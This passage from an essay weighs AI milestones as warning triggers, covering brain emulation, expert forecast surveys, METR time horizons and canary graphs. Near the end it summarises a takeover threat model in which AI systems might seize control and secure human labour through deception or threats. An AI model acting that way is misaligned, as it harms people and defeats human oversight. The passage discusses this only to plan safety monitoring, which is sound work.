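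Schons is more optimistic. If a fly-sized emulation succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

### Before or after AGI

The 2026 analysis concludes that a human emulation is very unlikely to come before AGI, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even after superintelligent AI took over the research, the author thinks emulation would take at least another six months, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, tissue takes weeks to prepare, and a cautious team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. Scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes. I find it convincing that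 AGI would come first if it is as close as the author thinks. If AGI were 50 years away, emulation might well come first.

Human emulation would not work as a trigger because it would come too late. If AGI is developed first by another route, emulation would come after it. If emulation comes first, it is already a human-level machine, so the signal is late almost by definition.

The second case might leave some time, depending on the bottleneck. If computers are the last thing to be ready, the first emulation could be a billion-dollar project. Sandberg thought emulations would start to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million each. At the roadmap's rates of progress, that thousandfold fall in price would take 11 to 19 years. The 2026 analysis also puts early emulations at around $40,000 per hour for a mind running at one to five times human speed, which is 40 to 200 times the cost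 of a senior professional. A copied brain may also be slow to improve itself, according to Korb and Orseau.

But if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers may already be cheap when the breakthrough comes. A single project could then run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones, and society would have hardly any time to prepare. Sandberg warned that people might have stopped watching the field by then because it had seemed to make no progress for years.

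### Would a mouse give enough warning?

A mouse emulation would come before a human one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the gap between them from the number of synapses. A mouse has about 0.1% as many as a person, so computers would need to improve by another factor of 1,000, which is three tenfold improvements. If each tenfold improvement takes 3.7 years, the gap is 11 years, and if each takes 6.4 years, it is 19. Either would be long enough to build a field the size of AI governance.

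This calculation works only if computing power is the bottleneck. Chips that can run a simple model of a human brain already exist, so I suspect the gap now depends more on scanning and neuroscience. Schons's dates still leave roughly a decade between mouse and human, because someone has to pay for a scan about a thousand times larger. If AI does the research, as in the 2026 analysis, the gap could shrink to months.

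A mouse emulation would also be a warning sign only for human emulation. It would be poor evidence about AGI from other routes, because a laboratory could emulate a mouse in the 2030s whether or not language models were about to reach AGI. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so a group that waited for a mouse emulation might not start work until after transformative AI had arrived.

The trained fly looks like a better trigger for anyone concerned about emulation itself. Passing that test would show that researchers can recover what an animal has learned from a scan of its dead brain. This is the part of the neuroscience that could otherwise arrive without warning, and after a success in a fly, researchers would still have to scale up to mice and people.

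### Does emulation research speed up other AI?

Some people in AI safety used to hope that emulations would be a safer kind of AGI because they would start with human values. Schons began his research partly for this reason but has become less sure of it. Critics of emulation research now argue that it would make matters worse unless it succeeded completely. They say that before anyone can copy a whole person, researchers will have working models of parts of the brain, perhaps including how the cortex learns. An AI company could enlarge one of these models and train it on its own data, producing a system with some of the brain's abilities but without the rest of what makes a person decent.

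Researchers could try to avoid this by copying a brain without its ability to learn, but the copy would soon stop behaving like the original and might be no more useful than a language model. They could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they failed to measure, but that would tend to make the copy more capable without making it more human.

The 2026 analysis estimates that the effect on AI is tiny. Its author guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives an effect of 0.21%, or less than a day for each year until AGI. In support, the author lists the main advances in deep learning and finds that only the original idea of a neural network and the networks long used for images owe much to the brain.

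I don't think this answers the critics. The estimate averages over years in which neuroscience had little to offer, but the critics worry about what happens if emulation research starts to work. The author allows for a 20% chance per decade of a sudden discovery that brings AGI five years closer. That raises the figure from 3% to 10%, which still amounts to only a few days for each year until AGI, because emulation gets such a small share of the credit. But a project that found the brain's learning method would deserve nearly all the credit.

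Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a narrower case for mapping it. He thinks a whole-brain connectome could help researchers understand the regions behind innate drives such as compassion, which are much less studied than the cortex, and that this understanding would be more useful for making AI safe than for making it powerful. He expects the connectome to add little to what thousands of papers have already revealed about the cortex, and he points out that a snapshot of a brain reveals more about what an animal knows than about how it learns.

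If the critics are right, mouse emulation has another defect as a trigger. AI companies could immediately use a working copy of a mouse's cortex, so reaching the milestone would itself shorten the time left to respond.

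## How well experts foresaw the dates and order of milestones

Anyone who uses a milestone as a trigger assumes that people know roughly which abilities will come before AGI, and by how many years. AI researchers have been forecasting dates for milestones since 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to check this assumption.

AI Impacts wrote its task list for this purpose. Grace, who leads the project, asked the public for suggestions in March 2016. She wanted tasks from every part of the field, some nearly achievable and others very hard. She also hoped to include specific technical problems, such as learning from a single example, and large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers.

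Many of the tasks became harder between her draft and the list that AI Impacts used. In the final list, a machine had to transcribe speech in a noisy room instead of a quiet one, and recognise a new object from one picture instead of about ten. A machine mathematician originally had to prove theorems that a journal would publish, but in the final list it also had to come up with the theorems, and the journal had to be a top one. The Putnam, a contest for university students, replaced the Olympiad gold medal.

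For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would manage 32 tasks. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so 24 to 52 people judged each task. Respondents expected machines to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years.

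### From three answers to one date

Half of the respondents estimate how likely a task is to become feasible within three given periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a time t and a probability p.

The researchers then fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a curve F(t) that rises from 0 at the date of the survey towards 1, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and scale. They choose the two numbers that make

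(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. Finally, they average everyone's curves year by year. The median date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The survey's date for a milestone is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the date a typical respondent would name. Suppose three people put the chance that AI will be able to do some task by 2030 at 25%, 30% and 95%. The average is 50%, so the survey's date is 2030, although two of the three think it will probably take longer.

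The curves can also misstate what people believe, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a respondent who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves barely changed the overall result, so such errors mostly cancel out. The method of combining people's forecasts can matter more. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues' average has AI writing a bestseller by 2049, while Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give 2059 by taking the median across respondents of each of the curve's two numbers.

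### All tasks or all jobs

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report two repeats of the survey, from 2022 and 2023. The results of a fourth round, from December 2024, came out only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. These are the median dates for two versions of human-level AI:

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply |
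| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, around the release of ChatGPT. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people who had answered in 2016. Their median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

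The 2024 figures deserve some caution. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, only 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

The difference between the last two columns is a framing effect, in which people answer much the same question differently when the wording changes. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job, so the date for all occupations should not be much later than the date for all tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Adamczewski shows that the fitted curves didn't create this gap, because when researchers gave the probability of each within 20 years, the median answer was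 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and name one they expected to be among the last, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without serious disruption. But even within the question about tasks, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

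Someone planning a trigger in 2016 would have expected very different amounts of warning depending on whether the forecast was worded in terms of tasks or jobs. The median forecast for translation at the level of an unskilled bilingual was 2024, which was 37 years before the median date for machines being able to do every task and 112 years before the median date for every job.

The same survey doesn't settle whether AI research will be automated before or after AGI. In every large region, the median respondent expected machines to take at least 80 years to automate AI researchers' job, though the overall median for doing every task was 45 years. A 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex suggests that researchers put their own job so late because they know its difficulties in detail, whereas they imagine writing a bestseller only vaguely. By December 2024, forecasters expected that within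 a year AI would close most of its gap with the best human performance on a set of research-engineering tasks. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that a model had passed the median human expert on those tasks by May.

### Eight forecasts from 2016

The forecasts for single tasks are easier to check. In this table, the expected year is 2016 plus the median wait that Grace and colleagues report, and "on time" means within two years of the expected year.

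| Task | Expected | Met | Result | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best people | 2019 | Not shown | Late | Clear |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | On time | Open |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | Not shown | Late | Clear |
| Translate as well as an unskilled bilingual | 2024 | By 2025 | On time or early | Open |
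| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Early | Clear |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2023 | Early | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2050 | 2025 | Early | Clear |
| Choose and prove theorems for top journals | 2059 | Undecided | Undecided | Open |

Two of the games gave clear enough results. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm described a program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker, though it never entered the World Series of Poker. In *Agent57* (2020), Badia and colleagues reported that a DeepMind program had passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

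In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to meeting the StarCraft milestone. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, but the best players could still beat it, and it got its information from the game's software instead of from video. Grace's draft had not mentioned video, so AlphaStar came closer to meeting that version.

Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, had the shortest median predicted wait of all 32 tasks. The organisers of an annual contest for Angry Birds programs found that people still played better than the programs in 2019, and nobody seems to have announced a machine win since. This may mean only that few well-funded groups tried. The later surveys define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, both of the "late" games may have been feasible for some time.

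In vision, *Zip-NeRF* (Barron and colleagues, 2023) turned photographs of whole houses into smooth video along a path that no camera had taken. Whether this completes AI Impacts' task depends on whether a large set of photographs is a fair substitute for the short video in the task.

The largest error was in mathematics. Shao and colleagues reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that their model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, in which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for about a year, so the model may have seen some solutions, but the forecast was still wrong by about 25 years. If the proofs of 2026 meet the last task, that forecast was wrong by 33 years. It is unclear whether they do, because the task requires a machine to choose its own theorems and succeed routinely.

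Three tasks came early, two came late and one was on time. Translation was either on time or early, and the last task is undecided.

Later surveys gave better forecasts for mathematics, but they were still much too late. VentureBeat reports that the median forecast in a 2023 survey was 22 years (2045) for publishable theorems and 27 years (2050) for solving a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published its disputed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after that survey.

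Grace and colleagues, however, compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later. Part of this shift is an artefact, because the fitted curves start at the date of the survey. Any task with a 2016 forecast earlier than 2023 therefore had to move later when the researchers asked again, even if a machine could already do it. But some of the delays were real. The 2016 median forecast for folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant was 2022, and in 2023 researchers still considered it something AI had yet to learn.

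### Whether the order held

Apart from the two late games, researchers predicted the order in the table fairly well. The other six tasks form 15 pairs. If the last task counts as met in 2026 or later, the task that researchers expected first came first in 13 of them. Atari apparently came before translation, the reverse of what researchers expected. The order of the remaining pair, translation and the filmed scene, is unclear because nobody knows exactly when translation passed the level of an unskilled bilingual.

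This record is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the 13 correct pairs include a mathematics task. Researchers had predicted that those tasks would come decades after everything else in the table, so the order could be right even if the dates were very wrong. Comparing mathematics with writing is a harder test. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. The theorems seem to have come first, although an AI may have written a bestseller without this being disclosed.

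This mistake fits Hilton's argument that mathematics is easy for machines to practise because they can check the results. Researchers ranked the tasks mostly by how hard they are for people, and few people can prove a new theorem. The mistake is serious for a trigger because AGI would have to do many things that nobody can check automatically. A predicted order that is reliable only within games, or only within mathematics, is little help in predicting how long other tasks will take.

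### Forecasts made in 2026

A smaller set of forecasts shows the same problem over a few months. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), goes back over ten predictions that its writer had made in January. In each of five categories, the writer had named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. This was how they stood in mid-August:

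| Category | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
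| Designing games | Make a cheap visual novel: probably possible | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference: arguably done |

If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten milestones should be reached by the end of the year (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5). By mid-August, with four and a half months left, two clearly had been and two more arguably had. The writer estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than the forecasts had implied. This is a respectable result, though two AI models did much of the scoring and disagreed about the birthday party milestone.

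Experts predicted the order of the milestones less accurately than the total. In January the birthday party looked much more likely than the mathematics paper, but by August machines had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and nobody had documented a party organised entirely by an AI. The mathematics paper counts as only arguably done because several people doubted that an AI could explain its own research well enough to write it up. The writer points out that the milestones had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

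The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made forecasts that will be easier to score because they use a benchmark from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

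| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year of an eight-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agree about 2026 but differ by nine years about the next step. The experts' two medians also imply that progress will slow sharply. To grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December, the horizon must double about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median is 2030. The two medians may come from different people, so no one on the panel necessarily expects exactly this slowdown.

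No one can score the panel's first forecast until the year ends, but there is some reason to think it was low. By early March, *Hurtling through 2026* had judged a January forecast of METR's closely related 50% horizon too conservative. METR also added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark on 8 May, before the panel had finished answering.

### Which errors hurt a trigger

A trigger can still work as planned even if the forecast dates are wrong. If translation and AGI both arrive 15 years sooner than expected, the gap between them stays the same, so a group that waited for translation has as much time as it planned. This is the main advantage of a trigger over a fixed calendar date.

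If milestones arrive in a different order than expected, a trigger can be useless, because AGI may come before the milestone. The surveys are little help in avoiding this. Under the median forecasts from the 2016 survey, a group that waited for machines to automate AI research would have started work at least 35 years after machines could do everything.

The eight forecasts also contain a less obvious error, in the time between milestones. The researchers expected 25 years between the Atari games and the Putnam, but it took five, because Atari came five years early and the Putnam 25 years early. Suppose that a group in 2016 had wanted ten years to prepare for a machine that could match the best Putnam entrants, and had chosen Atari as its trigger. It would have had the order right, and its signal would have come five years earlier than expected, but it would still have finished preparing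 five years after the machine arrived.

General acceleration shortens the gap in the same way. If AI progresses 50% faster than people assumed, a 12-year gap becomes 8 years.

Getting the order wrong therefore harms a trigger most. Getting the dates wrong harms it only if the forecasts for the milestone and for AGI are off by different amounts, and errors in date differed a great deal after 2016. Researchers' forecasts are a fair guide to which of two similar tasks will come first, but a poor guide to how many years will separate them. The median forecasts for AGI itself remain untested, and they still shift by 56 years depending on whether the question is about "tasks" or "occupations". A plan that depends on a gap of at least ten years needs better evidence than these surveys can provide.

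## Why thresholds fixed in advance go wrong, and how to choose better ones

Experts can misjudge when a machine will reach a milestone. A threshold can also fail when the machine reaches it on schedule, if the achievement doesn't mean what people expected.

### Six ways a threshold fails

Chess looked like a convenient test of reasoning because intellectual abilities tend to go together in people, and someone who plays chess very well can usually reason about other things too. Machines don't have to share this pattern. As *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out, a program can play good chess by searching through possible moves and rating the positions by rules of thumb, without any general ability to reason.

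Two people can apply a vague standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. Testing the model again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much work counts as "most" and how much independence counts as "highly autonomous".

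Once a test is public, developers can train on similar questions, or the answers can get into the training data by accident. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 70, and a model can solve 60% of the questions by itself. If it has memorised the answers to 30 typical questions, it will also solve 60% of the other 70, which is 42, so it will score 72 and pass without being any better at the task.

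Many abilities are bundles of smaller ones that AI acquires at different times over several years. An executive assistant arranges meetings, answers routine letters, books travel and decides which callers deserve the boss's time. Companies may automate scheduling several years before they trust a machine to screen callers, and in the meantime human assistants will spend more of their day on the remaining tasks. Because the change happens gradually, people who agreed on the trigger "AI replaces executive assistants" could argue for years about whether it has been met.

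A milestone can also be clear and difficult but unnecessary for AGI. Doing the laundry in a stranger's house takes skilled hands, for example, but an AI could match people at most cognitive work without being able to do it. A group that waited for a laundry robot before starting work might see AGI arrive first.

Finally, the most convincing milestones tend to come late. A firm may wait for regulators, new software and its customers' confidence before replacing its accountants. A trigger tied to accounting job losses would therefore go off some time after machines could do the work, when laboratories might already have much more capable systems.

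### When moving the goalposts is fair

When people say that a test never measured intelligence after a machine has passed it, they may be avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, but they may also be right. Computer chess, for example, showed that chess takes less general reasoning than many people had assumed.

The earlier Bayesian example helps to separate the two. There, success raised the probability of AGI within 20 years from 20% to 40%. Suppose the winning system turns out to be narrow, and a sceptic says this should raise the probability only to 22%. That can be reasonable, because the 40% was an average over all the ways a machine might have succeeded. But if half of those ways were narrow, a general success must raise the probability to 58% to keep the average at 40%. Anyone who discounts a narrow success therefore has to be ready to give extra weight to a general one, and should be able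 to describe what it would look like.

If the sceptic says that no kind of success would have moved them past 22%, they imply that the test was always a poor one. They would then have learned little from a failure either, so they can't cite the machine's earlier failures as strong evidence that AGI is far away.

One good sign is that the critics propose a new test that could prove them wrong. The researchers who disputed Microsoft's translation claim in 2018 did this by having raters compare whole articles, and evaluators kept the stricter rules when machines started to win under them. Another good sign is that the correction removes errors that lowered the machines' scores as well as errors that raised them, as when researchers rechecking ImageNet gave machines credit for any valid label. A critic who says only that the machine "doesn't really understand", and can't name anything it will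 fail to do as a result, has not offered a better test.

Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts, by weakening a definition until a current model meets it. Cotra thinks the term AGI is prone to this and tries to avoid using it.

A group that sets a trigger could agree in advance on how to handle such disputes. For example, the action might go ahead when a machine passes the test, unless critics show within six months that the same machine fails a named replacement test. The group could then correct a bad test, but no one could postpone the action forever.

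### Finding warning signs in a map of missing abilities

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgment. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a more systematic way to choose them, and proposed three steps:

1. Experts name the abilities that machines still lack.
2. The experts draw these abilities as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely.
3. They pick out the abilities on which many others depend, and those that form a bottleneck because there is no other way to reach something important.

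The first step is to ask experts which human abilities machines lack, instead of asking them to forecast. Machine-learning researchers have no training in predicting the path to human-level AI, but they know where their methods fail, and psychologists know which human abilities they don't see in machines. For a first trial, Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, interviewed 25 people, including nine machine-learning researchers, three philosophers and a specialist in animal cognition. They asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do. The interviews produced a list of more than 30 missing abilities, including common sense, reading comprehension, answering open-ended questions about images, and searching for mathematical proofs.

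A small part of the resulting graph shows how the remaining steps work. It has seven abilities. Abstract representation, which means compressing what the machine perceives into reusable concepts, leads to flexible memory, which means storing knowledge so that the machine can find and change it later. Memory then leads to five others:

- reinterpreting old information in the light of new facts, which requires finding and altering what the machine has stored;
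- learning from data that keep changing;
- learning continually instead of in one long training run;
- planning when the reward comes long after the action, which requires remembering what the machine did;
- reasoning by analogy, which requires comparing a new case with stored ones.

Memory has five outgoing arrows and representation has one, so memory is the canary in this part of the graph. If we also count indirect connections, representation leads to six abilities and memory to five. Representation would also give an earlier warning. In the full graph, it has additional direct arrows to grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation, and Cremer and Whittlestone name it as a canary too.

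To choose a trigger from such a graph, we also need to know how many years each arrow represents. Suppose that memory comes five years after representation, and the other abilities come two years after memory. A group that needs four years to prepare can then wait for representation, which leaves seven years, but not for memory, which leaves two, even though memory has more arrows in the small graph. The published graphs don't include these times. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their method assumes some delay between a canary and what follows it, and that progress after some canaries could be very rapid.

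The choice of canaries also depends a lot on who draws the arrows, because adding a few can turn an ordinary ability into a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone drew both of their published graphs themselves and presented them as illustrations, not results. Their 2020 graph had two canaries. Their 2021 graph, based on the same interviews, had a third, the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions.

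Some canaries are also hard to observe. There is no agreed way to look inside a neural network and tell whether it has the right kind of abstract representations. People would have to infer this from its progress in grammar or mathematics, which come later in the graph, so they would lose much of the early warning.

Flexible memory is easier to test and has held up fairly well as a choice. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence still listed flexible long-term memory and learning on the job as core weaknesses of AI agents, and connected them with the agents' trouble on long, open-ended projects. Machines have become very good at mathematics in the meantime, but this doesn't count against choosing memory, because the graph links mathematics to representation, not memory.

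The method probably works better for narrower questions that experts can answer from experience, since nobody has experience of building AGI. In their other illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest asking people who run online political campaigns what currently limits their ability to manipulate voters. If they say voters soon notice they are talking to a bot, language experts could map what would make bots more convincing.

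Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms, because they think missing an important change is worse than monitoring a few abilities unnecessarily. They also warn that a good map of what AI lacks would help people trying to build AI.

### Newman's four criteria

A canary still needs a test that people can run. Steve Newman, a software engineer, gives four criteria for a good milestone in *Toward Better AI Milestones*:

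- The milestone is clear, unambiguous and easy to evaluate.
- Reaching it indicates a real effect on the economy and society.
- It relates directly to the question of interest and not to an easier substitute. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, for instance, while lacking the memory and reliability that a practising lawyer needs.
- Nobody can reach it by a trick that satisfies the wording but not the intention.

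The last criterion rules out "a machine publishes a work of fiction". A simple program called Racter did that in 1984, with a book of odd stories and aphorisms that interested people only because a computer had written it.

These criteria favour real work because it is harder to fake than an exam, but the work that remains to be done changes as AI improves. Many software projects keep a public list of requested changes, and a milestone could be based on the share that an AI can handle. If an AI can handle 60 of 100 requests, people will soon use it to clear those 60, leaving 40 that it can't handle. The share will therefore stay near zero however good AI becomes. Newman calls such milestones self-polluting, and the same thing would happen to jobs on freelance websites. One remedy is to count how many completed requests an AI completed without help, but that figure measures what people have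 already done with AI, not what the newest system could do.

Newman thought only two of his own proposals met all the criteria: excelling at the Putnam mathematics contest and doing laundry in an unfamiliar house. A model has since done the first, but the Putnam probably never belonged on the list, since a contest is a substitute for mathematical research much as the bar exam is a substitute for legal practice. Doing laundry is harder to fake, but AGI may not need that ability, as already noted.

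The list also has no criterion for timing, so a milestone could satisfy all four and still come too late to be useful as a trigger.

In early 2025, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Newman took a different approach in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He described the fastest and slowest paths to AGI he found credible, and listed signs that people outside the laboratories would see only on the fast one. For example, models would improve at tasks with no clear right answer as well as at mathematics and programming. Agents would work for hours on the open internet without falling for scams. Ordinary companies would be able to start using AI about as easily as they hire an employee, and researchers would find at least one major new technique every year. He expected the fast path to bring major progress on many of these in 2025 and nearly all in 2026, but even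 then he had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years.

Several indicators are better than one only if they can fail separately. In the Bayesian example, a second, independent success of the same strength would raise the probability of AGI from 40% to

(0.2 × 0.8²) / (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 0.128 / 0.200 = 64%

But if a single improvement in training causes both successes, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 40%. Records on three mathematics benchmarks are therefore much weaker evidence than one mathematics record combined with real progress at running a marketing campaign.

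### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

A pass-or-fail milestone also doesn't show how close a machine came to passing. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed a graded alternative, in which a system is a t-AGI if it can do most cognitive tasks better than most experts can in time t.

| Time for the expert | Examples of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | Recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
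| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Diagnose a patient, sit an exam, write a short article |
| 1 day | Review a scientific paper, negotiate a business deal |
| 1 month | Found a start-up, make a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because people can usually divide longer projects into parts. Ngo thinks time is a good measure of difficulty because staying on course over a long task is hard even for people. Long tasks also take models further from the situations in their training, and training on them takes more time and computing power. In 2023, he considered existing systems 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming 1-hour AGIs.

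Progress since then has been less orderly than the scale suggests. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, yet the best model failed most questions on a vision test where each question took people half a minute. The definition allows such exceptions because it covers only most tasks. But this makes it hard to use as a trigger, since someone would have to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them.

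METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes at a 50% success rate, whereas the forecasts described earlier use 80%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement starts with skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. It can be written as

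p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = h the chance is one half. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, chosen for simplicity, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always completed a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

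A time horizon of eight hours wouldn't mean AI could do a day's work in most jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals nobody has written down. The contractors timed on these tasks also lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years, so their times are closer to those of a new employee. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

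A continuous measure is useful for a trigger mainly because it lets a group estimate the time between the trigger and the danger. Suppose a group expects serious danger at a horizon of 128 hours and plans to act at 8 hours. The horizon has to double four times, which takes 16 months if it doubles every four months and 28 months if it doubles every seven. A long warning is hard to get. Even at the slower rate, a group that needs ten years would have to act about 17 doublings before the danger, when machines can only do tasks that take a person about three seconds.

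The measure also has an upper limit. To find where a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks can still measure a trigger at 8 hours, but not the 128-hour danger level in the example.

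Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive. Confirming that a task takes a month means paying a professional to spend a month on it, preferably several times.

Even within its range, the horizon is measured imprecisely. METR has removed or changed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published values. If a trigger is set close to a model's measured horizon, it could go off before a later correction shows that the model hadn't reached it. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the measurements of current models are noisy and easy to manipulate. One reply to the post accepts this but argues that a six-year trend, and similar trends in other datasets, don't depend on the few tasks that separate the newest models. That is a good defence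 of the trend, but a trigger usually depends on the latest measurement.

### Milestones defined by their effects

Nobody knows how many hours of software work would make an AI dangerous. Cotra therefore defines some milestones by what AI systems would bring about. One is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died.

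Self-sufficiency is directly relevant to Cotra's concern that AI systems might take over the world. If they killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply, they would shut down too. Self-sufficiency also depends on what people deploy, because an AI that could in principle run a power station can't keep itself going if nobody has given it the robots. In early 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

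She doesn't recommend waiting for this milestone. AI systems might take control while they still rely on people for physical work, and they could get that work by deception or threats. The milestone is useful for deciding what to watch for earlier, such as an AI system that takes steps to depend less on people.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of AI research into three stages. Imagine a laboratory where people and AI together make 100 units of progress a month:

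| Stage | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Without people, the AI makes at least some progress | 2 units without people |
| Parity | Removing the AI does more harm than removing the people | 40 units without people, 30 without AI |
| Supremacy | Removing the people speeds up progress | 105 units without people |

No major sector of the economy has ever clearly reached even adequacy. A modern farm has far better machines than a medieval one, but it would still harvest nothing without human labor. Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy and might already have reached it. She guessed that parity would come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy about a year after that.

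These stages matter more for safety than a chess title or a translation score, because an AI that can do most AI research can speed up everything that follows. For the same reason, they come late. On Cotra's guesses, a group that waited for parity would have around a year before human involvement only slowed the research down.

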